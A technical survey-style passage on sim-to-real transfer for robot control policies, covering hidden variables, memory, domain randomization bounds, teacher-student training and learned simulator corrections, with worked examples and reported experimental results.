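Remembering the history does not help if the observations have the same probabilities for every value of a hidden variable and the controller's actions do not affect that variable, because the belief is then the same after every history of a given length. This would happen in the two-action example if the controller could not tell G from B and never observed the reward. If the actions do change the hidden variable, memory can help even when the observations give no evidence about it, as alternating between A and B did in the two-state example.

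Sinha and Mahajan point out that research on learning with hidden state often implicitly assumes that the observations include the rewards. A policy that uses rewards as evidence about the hidden state in simulation will lose that evidence on a real robot that does not measure rewards.

Gathering evidence may also reduce reward by more than the evidence later adds. With a slip penalty of 2, the robot's long stride is the better choice only when its belief that its feet are wet is below 7.4%. If the belief starts at 20% and wetness does not change, it falls below that level after three long strides without a slip. Short strides take 14 steps without a slip, because they rarely slip even on wet feet. But at a belief of 20%, each long stride earns 0.068 less reward on average than a short one.

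The two-action example shows when testing stops being worthwhile. Suppose the controller may also wait in I for a reward of 0, and let a failure give a reward of −L instead of −1. Trying an action once and then using the result has a value of 0.9 × (1 − L)/2 + 3.84. When L exceeds about 9.5, this value is negative, and the best policy is to wait forever and never learn the setting.

Finally, the evidence may arrive too late. Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 1 and also breaks the gripper, ending the run. Under a memoryless policy that always chooses a₁, half the machines succeed at every attempt and earn 4.74, while the other half fail at once and lose 0.9, for an average of 1.92. No policy with memory can do better without a way to learn the setting before the first attempt, because the controller gets a second attempt only if the first succeeded, and repeating the same action is then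 correct anyway. A sensor that reported the setting in advance would raise the average to 4.74.

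## Training with memory in randomized simulators

A recurrent network can store the outcome of its last attempt, but it learns to use that outcome only if doing so increases reward during training. In a single simulator with a fixed Markov kernel, using history doesn't increase reward because a memoryless policy is already optimal. A policy therefore learns to use history only if the hidden variable varies during training.

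### What training has to vary

Suppose an engineer trains a recurrent network in the simulator fitted to one machine in setting 1 of the two-action example. The network learns to choose a₁, which always leads to G. No training history contains a case where a₁ led to B, so the network isn't trained to respond to one. On a machine in setting 2, the network's first attempt at a₁ leads to B. The network might then switch to a₂, or it might repeat a₁ forever and earn −4.74, as a memoryless policy would.

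If half the training episodes use setting 1 and half use setting 2, the best policy repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. If its first choice is a₁, it earns 4.74 on a machine in setting 1 and 2.94 on one in setting 2, where only the first attempt fails. Its sim-to-real gap in setting 2 is 1.80, compared with 9.47 for a policy that always chooses a₁.

The setting also has to persist in training as it does in reality, because remembering earlier attempts doesn't help if the simulator redraws the setting before each one.

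Training can also fail to teach the right behavior for a setting that is rare. If a fraction w of the training episodes use setting 2, learning to switch after a failure adds 7.67 × w to the average value, which is 3.84 when w is one half but only 0.08 when w is 1%. The smaller gain is an improvement of less than 2%, which a learning algorithm that estimates values from random samples can easily miss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a parameter range containing the true value is of little use if almost none of the probability lies near that value.

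### Domain randomization as a latent MDP

In domain randomization, the simulator draws parameters such as friction and payload at the start of each episode and usually keeps them fixed until the end. The policy does not observe them. Chen and colleagues model this as a latent MDP, a set of M MDPs with the same states and actions. The simulator picks one for each episode, and the policy does not observe which. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value across all M.

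Each of these MDPs has an optimal policy that is memoryless, but the latent MDP generally does not, because the identity of the chosen MDP is a hidden state.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example. A system has one state variable x, and the controller adds a correction u at each step:

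next x = a · x + u,

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a correction, x grows by 10% per step in size. A memoryless linear controller sets u = k · x, and x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, this requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1. For a = −1.1, k has to be between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k works for both. But if the controller sets u to −0.21 times the previous value of x, then x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step in both systems. This controller never works out which system it is in. One remembered number is enough to make the same fixed rule work for both.

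Chen and colleagues then bound the sim-to-real gap of the best policy for the latent MDP. They sum rewards over H steps without discounting, scaled so that the gap is at most H. Their bounds also depend on the diameter D. They assume that for any two states in any MDP in the set, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average.

The size of the gap depends on how different the MDPs are. They are δ-separated if, for every pair, there is at least one state and action where the next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least δ. With S states and δ-separation, the gap is at most a constant times

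D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴.

As the run gets longer, this grows only like (log H)³. Without separation, the gap is at most a constant times

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)),

which grows like √H apart from the logarithm. In both cases, the average loss per step approaches zero in long runs.

The proof compares the trained policy with one that a person could design. The designed policy tries actions whose outcomes differ between the candidate MDPs, eliminates candidates that do not fit the outcomes, and then follows the optimal policy for the one that remains. Suppose the designed policy's gap is at most C in every MDP. Its average gap is then also at most C. The trained policy has the highest average value, so its average gap is no larger. Since no gap is negative, the trained policy's gap in any one MDP is at most M × C. The factor M covers the case in which the trained policy performs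 worse in one MDP in order to perform better in the others, and that MDP is the real environment.

In the two-action example, one attempt identifies the setting. Over 1,000 steps, or 500 attempts, a policy that chooses at random on the first attempt and then uses the outcome loses 1 point on average, and a longer run would not increase that loss. A policy that chooses at random on every attempt loses 500 points on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that both randomization and memory are essential, because without randomization the policy never trains on some of the environments, and without memory it cannot identify the one it is in. In the worst case, omitting either one makes the loss proportional to H.

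The √H appears when environments are hard to tell apart. Suppose the right action succeeds only slightly more often than the wrong one, by a margin m. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/m² attempts, and each wrong choice in the meantime loses about m, so the total loss is about 1/m. This total rises as m shrinks, until the run is too short to detect the difference. The worst margin is therefore about 1/√H, with a loss of about √H.

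Chen and colleagues prove that for any history-dependent policy, there is a set of M MDPs, one of them the real environment, in which the gap is at least on the order of √(DMH). This lower bound has the same dependence on H as the upper bound, apart from the logarithm, but M appears to the power 0.5 in the lower bound and 1.5 in the upper bound.

These results describe how loss grows over very long runs and do not predict the loss of a particular robot. With natural logarithms and every other factor set to one, (log H)³ is larger than √H until H reaches about 24 million. At 50 decisions per second, that is five and a half days of walking.

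### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption is that the real environment is one of the simulated MDPs. When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing the exact real parameters is zero, so Chen and colleagues instead assume that the policy's value changes smoothly near them. The bound then contains the factor 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If "close" means that each of five independent parameters falls in the correct tenth of its range, p is one in 100,000. If the smoothness condition fails, the gap can again be proportional to H.

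The diameter condition rules out irreversible mistakes. The gripper that breaks on its first failure violates the condition, and the loss on the broken machines grows with the length of the run. A legged robot that cannot get up after a fall has the same problem.

The bounds also apply only to the best policy for the latent MDP, and training may not find it. Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the best linear controller with a given length of memory, but only under strict conditions. The sampled systems must be very similar, and training must start from a controller that already stabilizes all of them at no more than eight times the lowest possible cost. To find such a controller, they start with a short memory and gradually extend it. They acknowledge that the similarity condition may exclude sets of systems that one controller could stabilize.

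Two other restrictions matter for robots. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole on a cart, notes that all known bounds on the gap under domain randomization require a finite set of actions, while most robots use continuous commands. A latent MDP also keeps its hidden variable fixed for the whole episode, so it cannot represent feet that get wet and dry again. A designer can still simulate such feet and train a recurrent policy in that simulation.

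### Learning from a teacher

Reinforcement learning with long histories is slow because the network has to learn both which actions are good and what the history reveals. The teacher-student method separates these tasks. An engineer first trains a teacher policy whose inputs include the hidden variables, so the teacher faces an ordinary MDP. The student policy receives only the readings the real sensors would provide, along with some history. In a procedure called DAgger, the student acts in the simulator and learns to predict the action the teacher would have chosen in each situation. A simpler procedure, behavior cloning, trains the student on recordings of the teacher's runs.

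Using the hidden state in training can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Without it, that amount can grow exponentially with the length of the window, even if the window always determines the hidden state. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives an algorithm that trains with the hidden state and needs only a polynomial amount of data.

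In the two-action example, imitation gives the student a value of 3.84, the most that any policy can achieve without advance knowledge of the setting. The teacher always chooses the right action. The student cannot always do so on its first attempt, so it learns to choose each action half the time on that attempt. The outcome reveals the setting, and from then on the student can copy the teacher exactly.

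Imitating the teacher fails when the student has to gather information that the teacher already has. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a version of the Tiger problem in which opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong door gives 0, and listening subtracts 0.1 but reveals where the tiger is. The teacher is given the tiger's location, so it never listens. A student that imitates it never learns to listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages 0.5. Listening first would give 0.9.

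Imitation can fail even when the student has no way to gather information. In a second version, Li and colleagues remove the option of listening and raise the reward for correctly choosing the left door to 2. The teacher still opens each door half the time, so the student learns to choose at random and earns 0.75, whereas always choosing left would earn 1. The student is trained to match the teacher's actions, which don't reflect that the reward for the left door is twice the reward for the right.

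*RAIL* (2026) describes a navigation task with the same difficulty. The teacher observes all the neighboring grid cells and can move toward the goal without turning. The student observes only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to look around, which the teacher never demonstrates.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, bound the difference in value between teacher and student by

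2γ · r · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where r is the largest reward and ε is the largest difference between their action probabilities in any situation. If both have the same inputs, enough training can bring ε close to zero. If they have different inputs, ε may stay large however long training lasts. In the two-action example, ε is 0.5 because of the first attempt alone, so the bound is 90 with a discount factor of 0.9. The true average loss is 0.9. The bound assumes that the worst disagreement can recur at every step, but here it happens only once.

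One remedy is to make the teacher easier to imitate. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that extra information speeds up the teacher's training and raises its score, but also lets it rely on facts that the student cannot infer. Developers often compensate by training the student further with reinforcement learning. Both this paper's method and *RAIL* instead restrict the teacher to a representation that the student can also compute. Li and colleagues train the two policies together and, after each improvement to the teacher, pull it back toward the student's behavior. They prove that, in an idealized version, the student's updates are equivalent to a standard form of reinforcement learning, so the student can learn to listen in the tiger problem.

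Another option is to give the hidden variables only to the value estimator, which evaluates actions during training but does not run on the robot. The policy then learns from rewards rather than by copying a teacher that sees the hidden variables. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of method necessary when a task requires actions taken only to gather information, though it requires more computation.

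Randomness in the hidden state also favors reinforcement learning over imitating a teacher that observes that state. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that identifies the hidden state correctly except in a small fraction of readings. If the state follows deterministic rules, successive readings narrow it down, and a student with a long enough window of past readings comes close to matching the teacher. If the state changes at random, old readings become less useful for identifying the current state. In the worst case, the student misjudges the state at the same rate however long its window is, and its behavior drifts further from the teacher's with every step. Reinforcement learning trains the student to find the best action under the remaining uncertainty, rather than to copy decisions that depend on information it lacks.

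Their experiments on simulated walking and running agree with this. When the motors had no random noise, students trained with DAgger got the best scores on all three tasks, and reached them faster than reinforcement learning did. As motor noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook imitation. For a humanoid and a dog with a fixed level of motor noise, students also learned more from some teachers trained with higher noise than from the better-performing teacher trained at the correct level. Teachers trained with higher noise act more consistently across similar situations, so it matters less if the student confuses those situations.

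### Recurrent policies on real robots

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, ran an early test of memory on a physical robot. A Fetch arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The researchers trained entirely in simulation and randomized 95 parameters, including masses, friction, joint damping and the time between actions. They compared a recurrent policy that used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network designed to retain information over many steps, with a policy that received the last eight states and actions, and with memoryless policies.

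| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Window of eight past steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped, since the memoryless policy succeeded in none of ten trials without it and eight of twelve with it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the recurrent policy's 19-point lead over the policy with an eight-step window is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. The windowed policy did barely better than the memoryless one, but its window covers only a third of a second.

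A further test by Peng and colleagues, in which they trained the recurrent policy again with some parameters fixed, supports the exposure condition. On the real arm, the success rate fell from 89% to 48% when puck friction was fixed in training, to 29% when the time between actions was fixed, and to 25% when there was no sensor noise. Sensor noise is redrawn at every step and leaves nothing to remember, so the last result shows the value of robustness to noise rather than of inference.

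The comparison did not include a recurrent policy trained without randomization. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) tested such policies on Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*. They trained ten LSTMs and ten memoryless networks of about the same size in a single simulator, and ten more of each with randomized joint damping, masses and center of mass. In the single simulator, the LSTMs earned much more reward than the memoryless networks. On the robot, both types of these networks performed about equally, and neither could walk reliably. All the LSTMs trained with randomization walked for at least 40 seconds.

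Siekmann and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to overfitting, because a network with memory can exploit more details of one simulator's physics. They also tested the policies in simulation with ten sets of randomly drawn parameters, stopping each run after 40 seconds. The LSTMs trained without randomization lasted the full time with five of the sets but fell within two seconds with four others. The LSTMs trained with randomization always lasted 40 seconds, while memoryless networks trained the same way averaged 22 seconds. The test favors the policies trained with randomization because its parameters came from the ranges used in their training.

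The randomized memoryless policies shook so much on the real Cassie that the researchers stopped using them for fear of damaging the robot, so there are no measurements of them there. The researchers attributed the shaking to the wide randomization ranges, which the recurrent policies handled.

Memory can also go into a predictive model instead of the policy. In *Self-Adapting Recurrent Models for Object Pushing from Learning in Simulation*, Cong, Görner and colleagues (2020) simulated 300 objects with different sizes, masses and friction, and trained an LSTM to predict how each would move when pushed. On a real arm, a planner used these predictions to choose pushes, and the model adapted to a new object in fewer than five pushes. A memoryless policy trained on a single simulated object worked only for that object.

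### How much history to use

More recent comparisons on humanoid robots also favor memory, though not always longer memory. *VIRAL* (2025), which trains a camera-guided humanoid to walk and handle objects, compares student policies that receive one step, a window of steps, or a history processed by an LSTM. The policies with history consistently did better than the single-step policy, and longer histories improved performance further but required more computation.

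*Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) compares four networks on the same task. An LSTM and a similar recurrent network carried memory forward indefinitely, while a feed-forward network and a transformer received the last 25 steps. The LSTM was best on most measures, including total reward and the difficulty of the terrain it could cross. The transformer tracked the commanded speed most accurately, and the feed-forward network did worst overall. Since the transformer and the feed-forward network received the same 25 steps, the difference between them comes from how they process history rather than how much of it they receive.

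Whether a longer memory helps also depends on the training method. In Song and colleagues' experiments with noisy motors, lengthening the window from two observations to four did not help students that imitated a teacher. It sometimes helped policies trained by reinforcement learning, but it also made them take longer to train. These results fit their theory of randomly changing states.

### Overfitting and caution

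A history contains far more numbers than a single observation, and many of them say something about the simulator but nothing useful about the task. He and colleagues therefore train a summary of the history to keep information about the hidden variables and discard the rest. With Z for the summary, their training objective is to maximize

(information Z carries about the hidden variables) − α · (information Z carries about the history).

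The designer chooses α. If α is too high, the summary loses evidence the policy needs, and if it is too low, the summary keeps details of the simulator. This approach also needs no teacher policy, but the summary can describe only hidden variables that the simulator contains.

Randomization is the other defense against overfitting, but too much of it makes policies cautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested three randomization ranges. The average error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.20 m/s with the paper's chosen range and 0.27 m/s with the wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) similarly found that, across several simulated tasks, a narrow range often improved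 transfer and broadening it further could reduce the gain. The best range depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

Memory reduces this performance loss but does not eliminate it, because the training distribution acts as the policy's initial belief. For example, with a slip penalty of 2, the walking robot should take long strides only when the probability of wet feet is below 7.4%. Suppose wetness stays fixed during each run, and the robot's feet are wet in 5% of real runs but half of the training episodes. A policy with an accurate initial belief would start with long strides. The trained policy starts with a belief of 50%, and if it takes short strides while uncertain, it needs 30 steps without a slip before switching to long ones.

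Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty, with realistic dependencies between parameters. *Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomization, which starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the policy performs well enough. This makes wide ranges easier to learn, but good performance in simulation does not show how wide the ranges need to be for the real robot.

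### Variables outside the randomized set

Cong and colleagues describe the hope behind domain randomization, which is that with enough variety in training, a real object may look like one more variation. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this. A variable missing from the simulator is a more basic problem than a randomization range that is too narrow. Yao and colleagues note that these methods either sacrifice optimal performance or cannot model phenomena outside a predefined structure.

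A missing variable may still resemble one that the simulator randomizes. Suppose a simulator doesn't model wet feet but makes the ground slippery in 20% of episodes, with the same slip rates as wet feet. A policy trained there will shorten its stride after two slips in a row, which is also right for wet feet. But because slippery ground stayed slippery in training, the policy will keep taking short strides until it has gone 63 steps without a slip, although the feet dry in about a dozen. The loss is small, because short strides on dry feet reduce the reward by only 0.04 per step.

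Memory can make things worse when the resemblance is misleading. Suppose a policy for the two-action example has trained on both settings, each fixed for the whole episode, and has learned to repeat an action after a success and switch after a failure. If it then runs on a machine whose setting flips after every attempt, every attempt after the first fails. The policy's average value is −3.84, while a memoryless coin toss would average 0. The history contains all the information needed for those attempts to succeed, but the policy learned to interpret it as if the setting stayed fixed.

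Slow variables pose a further problem because training episodes are short. They lasted about four seconds for the pushing arm and at most nine for Cassie, while the Go2 took 19 minutes to overheat. Even in a simulator with a thermal model, each motor's temperature would barely change during such an episode. The designer would have to start episodes at different temperatures for the policy to learn how a hot motor behaves. Deng and colleagues add that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much.

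Some real changes outside the simulator's description are harmless. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction and altered the contact in ways the simulator did not model. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. For Cassie, Siekmann and colleagues suspected that the simulated robot's center of mass was wrong. They randomized only the position of the pelvis's center of mass, by up to 25 cm in one direction, as a crude substitute for varying the whole robot's. They also widened a parameter's range whenever the robot's behavior seemed sensitive to it and its simulated value seemed wrong. The policies trained only in simulation, but observations of the real robot helped determine what the simulator varied.

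## Correcting the simulator with real histories

Engineers can use recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator as well as to choose what to randomize. They can compare the simulator's predictions with the recordings to find errors, then train a model to correct each predicted next state. Whether this works for a variable missing from the simulator depends on the model's inputs.

### Why a one-step correction fails

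The NAO humanoid's simulator treats the robot as a moving point. Suppose that at a given position and velocity, a steady robot follows its next command exactly, while one still wobbling from a sharp turn strays 5 cm to the side. If the robot was wobbling in a fifth of the recordings, the correction that minimizes squared error at that position and velocity shifts the simulated robot by 1 cm every time, which is wrong for both steady and wobbling robots. Because the shift is the same after a sharp turn as after a gentle one, training in the corrected simulator doesn't favor gentle turns.

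A larger network would not help, because the correction's inputs are the same in both cases. If the correction also reads the last second of motion, it can add the 5 cm only after sharp turns. The recent history substitutes for the balance variable that the simulator lacks.

In the two-action example, a correction fitted to complete runs from many machines would predict that the first attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail, and would then use that outcome to predict the later ones. If the simulator draws its outcomes from these predictions, it behaves as though each run had a fixed hidden setting, so a policy with memory can learn in the simulator to switch actions after a failure.

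The same argument holds in general. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of each next observed state given the history and action. If the correction gets the next-state probabilities right for every history and action, the simulator produces runs with the same probabilities as reality for any policy that acts on the observed history. The correct values do not depend on who collected the data, as long as the collector had no information beyond that history, whereas the values in a one-step fit can. Even with a history-based correction, the collector still determines which histories the data contain.

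### How ASTRA learns the correction

Deng and colleagues built a method called ASTRA on this idea. It starts with recordings of the real robot. For each recorded step, they reduce the robot's state to the variables the simulator has, reset the simulator to that state and apply the recorded action. This gives a real and a simulated next state for the same starting point and action.

A recurrent network, the encoder, then reads the recorded sequence of simplified states and actions and condenses it into a vector z. From z and the next action, three outputs predict

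- the next value of z, as a Gaussian distribution,
- the reward the real robot received, and
- the real next state in simplified form, with the simulator's own prediction as an extra input.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three errors. An engineer could train only the last output, the correction, but a network that learns only to predict position and velocity may discard information that matters for the task. The other two errors push z towards an information state, a kind of summary with a proven limit on lost reward.

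The policy also needs z on the real robot, so ASTRA trains a second encoder that reads the robot's own state history, while the rest of the model stays frozen. Training adjusts the second encoder until both encoders lead to the same distribution of the next z. ASTRA measures the gap between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples.

The policy trains in the corrected simulator. At each step, the first encoder computes z from the simulated history, and the policy chooses an action from z. The simulator then computes the next state, the correction overwrites it, and the reward predictor predicts the reward. On the robot, the second encoder provides z, and the policy runs without further training.

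### Tests on the NAO

Deng and colleagues trained policies in the point simulator for two tasks on a physical NAO. In the first task, the robot had to walk through a maze to a goal zone of 30 cm radius without hitting a wall. The data for the correction came from 50 recorded runs, which they rotated and shifted to make 200. In the second, the robot had 30 seconds to kick a ball into a goal, and the correction data came from 200 runs with random actions. They trained each method with three seeds and ran 20 trials per seed.

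| Method | Maze success (± standard deviation) | Kicking success (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 73% ± 5 | 56% ± 5 |
| Recurrent correction | 53% ± 6 | 37% ± 22 |
| COMPASS | 50% ± 8 | 40% ± 25 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 51% ± 17 | 10% ± 1 |
| Basic randomization | 33% ± 31 | 12% ± 4 |
| Simulator training, then fine-tuning on recordings | 31% ± 10 | 8% ± 1 |
| Direct transfer | 27% ± 21 | 7% ± 3 |
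| Learning from recordings alone | 17% ± 14 | 5% ± 3 |

The recurrent correction is neural-augmented simulation, an older method that trains only on the error in the next state. COMPASS is a stronger form of domain randomization that varies friction, foot slips, noise and timing. Rapid motor adaptation gives the policy a memory, which it uses to estimate the simulator's physical parameters. This method did well in the maze but poorly at kicking, where the variables that mattered were probably not among those parameters.

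ASTRA's 20-point lead over the recurrent correction in the maze is more than four standard errors across seeds, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. In kicking, the recurrent correction's results varied so much between seeds that ASTRA's 19-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. Both history-based corrections clearly beat direct transfer in kicking on average, but only ASTRA did so consistently.

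In successful maze runs, the path averaged 10.9 m with direct transfer and 12.3 m with ASTRA, because the ASTRA policy took corners wider. This suggests that the correction helped partly by making the policy more cautious. The recurrent correction and COMPASS led to paths just as long but fewer successes, so caution alone does not explain ASTRA's higher success rate.

These tests do not cover the hardest kind of missing variable, one that no sensor measures, such as wet feet. The second encoder may use anything the robot senses, including variables that the simulator omits. For example, the point simulator has only position and velocity, but the NAO's localization system also provides the robot's heading. Heading is therefore like motor temperature, which a sensor can measure. The correction itself receives only simplified states, so it does have to infer the rest from history.

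### Rewards and recordings

Deng and colleagues tested which errors matter in a long maze, with a detailed simulation of a four-legged robot standing in for reality. Over ten seeds, ASTRA succeeded in 40% of runs and the recurrent correction in 27%. ASTRA's success rate fell to 35% without correcting the error in the next z, and to 29% without correcting the reward error. Most of the gain therefore comes from predicting reward, which requires someone to measure rewards on the real system. In a shorter maze, the researchers also lengthened the robot's legs by a quarter after training. The policy still succeeded in 65% of runs, compared with 21% for direct transfer.

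They then varied the amount of data from 50 to 300 runs, using five seeds for each amount. Success rose fastest between 50 and 150 runs and levelled off after 200. Doubling the data from 150 to 300 runs improved success by less than 10%. Success with the recurrent correction followed the same pattern but was lower, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the gap.

### Learned motor models

ASTRA's correction has to account for everything the simulator gets wrong. A narrower approach is to learn a model of the motors and simulate the rest of the robot with standard physics. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. Each motor has internal states that no sensor measures, such as those of its built-in controller. The researchers trained a small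 network, the actuator network, to predict a joint's torque from its velocity and its distance from the commanded position, using the current values and those from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier.

The researchers collected over a million samples in less than four minutes by sampling each of ANYmal's 12 identical motors 400 times a second. On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for an ideal motor model that assumes an instant response. Policies trained with the ideal model, or with a physical motor model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week, could not take a single step without falling. A policy trained with the actuator network walked for five minutes without a failure.

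A short history works well for this problem. Hwangbo and colleagues advise a window longer than all the communication delays and the motor's mechanical response time combined, but warn that closely spaced readings encourage overfitting. ANYmal can also measure torque, so the network could be trained directly on those measurements. In *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform for competing robots, a similar network predicted motor velocity better with ten past steps than with one or five. It learned the system's delay from the history, so the simulator did not need a separate queue of pending commands.

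In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to model the air-filled artificial muscles that drive a robot arm. The muscles' response depends on their past motion, so the network reads past positions and commands and outputs a torque. The simulator computes where that torque would move the arm, and training reduces the distance between that position and the recorded one. This method needs no torque sensors, which many robots lack. After the network was trained on 1.4 hours of random motion, policies trained in simulation could catch a ball in a cup and return table tennis balls on the real arm. A physical model of the muscles was substantially less accurate, even with 37 fitted parameters.

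A policy can exploit the errors of a learned model, so Schneider and colleagues train five networks and pick one at random at every simulated step. They also penalize the policy for actions where the networks' predictions differ. The ensemble helped most when data were scarce, and 33 minutes of data were enough to learn a reaching task with it.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead the model should have to predict during training. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, fitted small networks that read three steps of joint history and add a torque to each simulated joint. When they fitted the networks one step at a time, resetting the simulator to the recorded state after each step, the retrained policies could be worse than the original. Because of the resets, the networks were never trained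 on their own accumulated errors. Schneider and colleagues found no consistent gain from fitting several steps at once, but they could train by gradient descent, while Dao and Fern used a random search.

Dao and Fern's preferred method matches the overall distribution of the readings and ignores their order. They tied a spring to one leg of a real Go2 and collected just over four minutes of walking data. After retraining, the error on a walk that should have covered 4 m fell from 2 m to 18 cm. But the force of a spring depends on the joint's current angle, so this test does not show that history was necessary.

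A learned network with memory is not always the best motor model. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a purpose-built model predicted torque more accurately than two kinds of recurrent network in all five walking tests. The paper attributes the difference to the networks' difficulty with data unlike their training data.

### Corrections inside a world model

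When a robot's main sensor is a camera, correcting the next observation directly means correcting every pixel. A world model avoids this by compressing each image into a latent state, a short vector, and predicting how that vector will change. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model in simulation, freezes it and adds a small network that corrects its predictions. About 17 minutes of human driving were enough for a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, to follow its lane well. Unlike ASTRA, the method needs no rewards from the real robot.

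Lanier and colleagues also reversed the Duckiebot's controls, like the reversed motor leads in the two-action example. Their method was the only one they tested that completed laps. It could succeed because all the recordings for this test came from a robot with reversed controls. The correction depends only on the current latent state and action, so if half the recordings had come from a normal robot, it would have averaged the two behaviors. Lanier and colleagues assume that the current observation contains everything relevant, and leave hidden state to future work. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) does start from a partially observed robot, and pretrains its world model in a simulator that reveals the full state.

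Another option is to learn a new correction each time the hidden variable changes. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that pushes a box to a target. A hidden weight moved the box's center of mass without changing its appearance, and success on the real arm fell from 87% to 0%. After the researchers trained a correction on three attempts, totaling only 24 video frames, success rose to 90% over 30 runs.

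Here the three attempts are the history, and the correction stores what they revealed. This works for a variable that stays fixed, but each new setting needs a new correction. In simulation, the correction for the weighted box reduced success with the ordinary box from 85% to 54%. Suliga and colleagues also found that accurate predictions did not guarantee good control. A correction trained on the ordinary box removed almost as much prediction error as one trained on the weighted box, but success with the weighted box was 6% instead of 72%.

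### Making simulated and real histories look alike

*BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) leaves the simulator's physics unchanged and trains one encoder for both simulated and real histories. The method sets the simulator to the configuration visible at some point in a real recording, then replays the recorded actions for a few dozen steps. The encoder reads the images and actions from both the recording and the replay, along with any joint or velocity readings. Its training loss combines the error in predicting the real reward, the error in predicting the next latent state, and the distance between the predictions that follow from the two histories. Histories with similar consequences therefore get similar vectors, even if the images look different. The policy trains on these vectors in simulation and uses the same encoder on the robot.

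On a low-cost arm that pushed a T-shaped block, BIFROST succeeded in 50% of trials, against 18% for direct transfer and 42% for a method that adapts images and dynamics separately. With three seeds, the 8-point lead over separate adaptation is only about 1.2 standard errors. The evidence is stronger in a simulated maze with a forward-facing camera, where the robot has to remember what it has passed. Over ten seeds, BIFROST reached 50% and the best alternative 37%. With an overhead camera, BIFROST reached 68% and separate adaptation 67%.

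Lin and Sun also map simulated and real states into a shared space, but their maps use only the current state. The maps can distinguish simulated states from real ones, but not real states on snow from real states on dry ground.

Pairing histories causes a problem when small differences decide the outcome. If the real gripper holds an object and the simulated one drops it, the two histories now have different consequences, but training still pulls their vectors together. An encoder also cannot supply experience that the simulator never produces, such as a failure of a₁ in a simulator that contains only setting 1.

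### When the recordings are not enough

Some hidden variables leave no trace in the history until they take effect. Yao and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks without a camera and hits an unseen step. Suppose this happens 30% of the time. A correction trained on squared error would always predict 30% of a stumble, which never happens in reality. A correction that draws from a distribution could produce full stumbles at the right rate, but ASTRA's state correction and many others output a single value.

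Yao and colleagues instead take the missing information from the simulator, which does contain the step. They run a transition in the simulator, extract the hidden variable's effect from the outcome, and translate it into the corresponding real outcome. In a test between two simulators with a humanoid on uneven blocks, this reduced the prediction error to 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a model that used only the current observation and action. Corrections based on the history brought smaller gains in such tests.

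The recordings also have to cover the new policy's behaviour, which retraining changes. The error of Hwangbo and colleagues' actuator network rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres on data from the policies trained with it. Schneider and colleagues recorded smooth motions, and policies that moved more jerkily transferred less well. Dao and Fern suggest recording the retrained policy and fitting the correction again, but the first policy has to work well enough to produce useful data. Their policy for Digit, a humanoid robot, always fell when it tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, the fitted simulator did not reproduce the fall, and the retrained policies fell in the same way.

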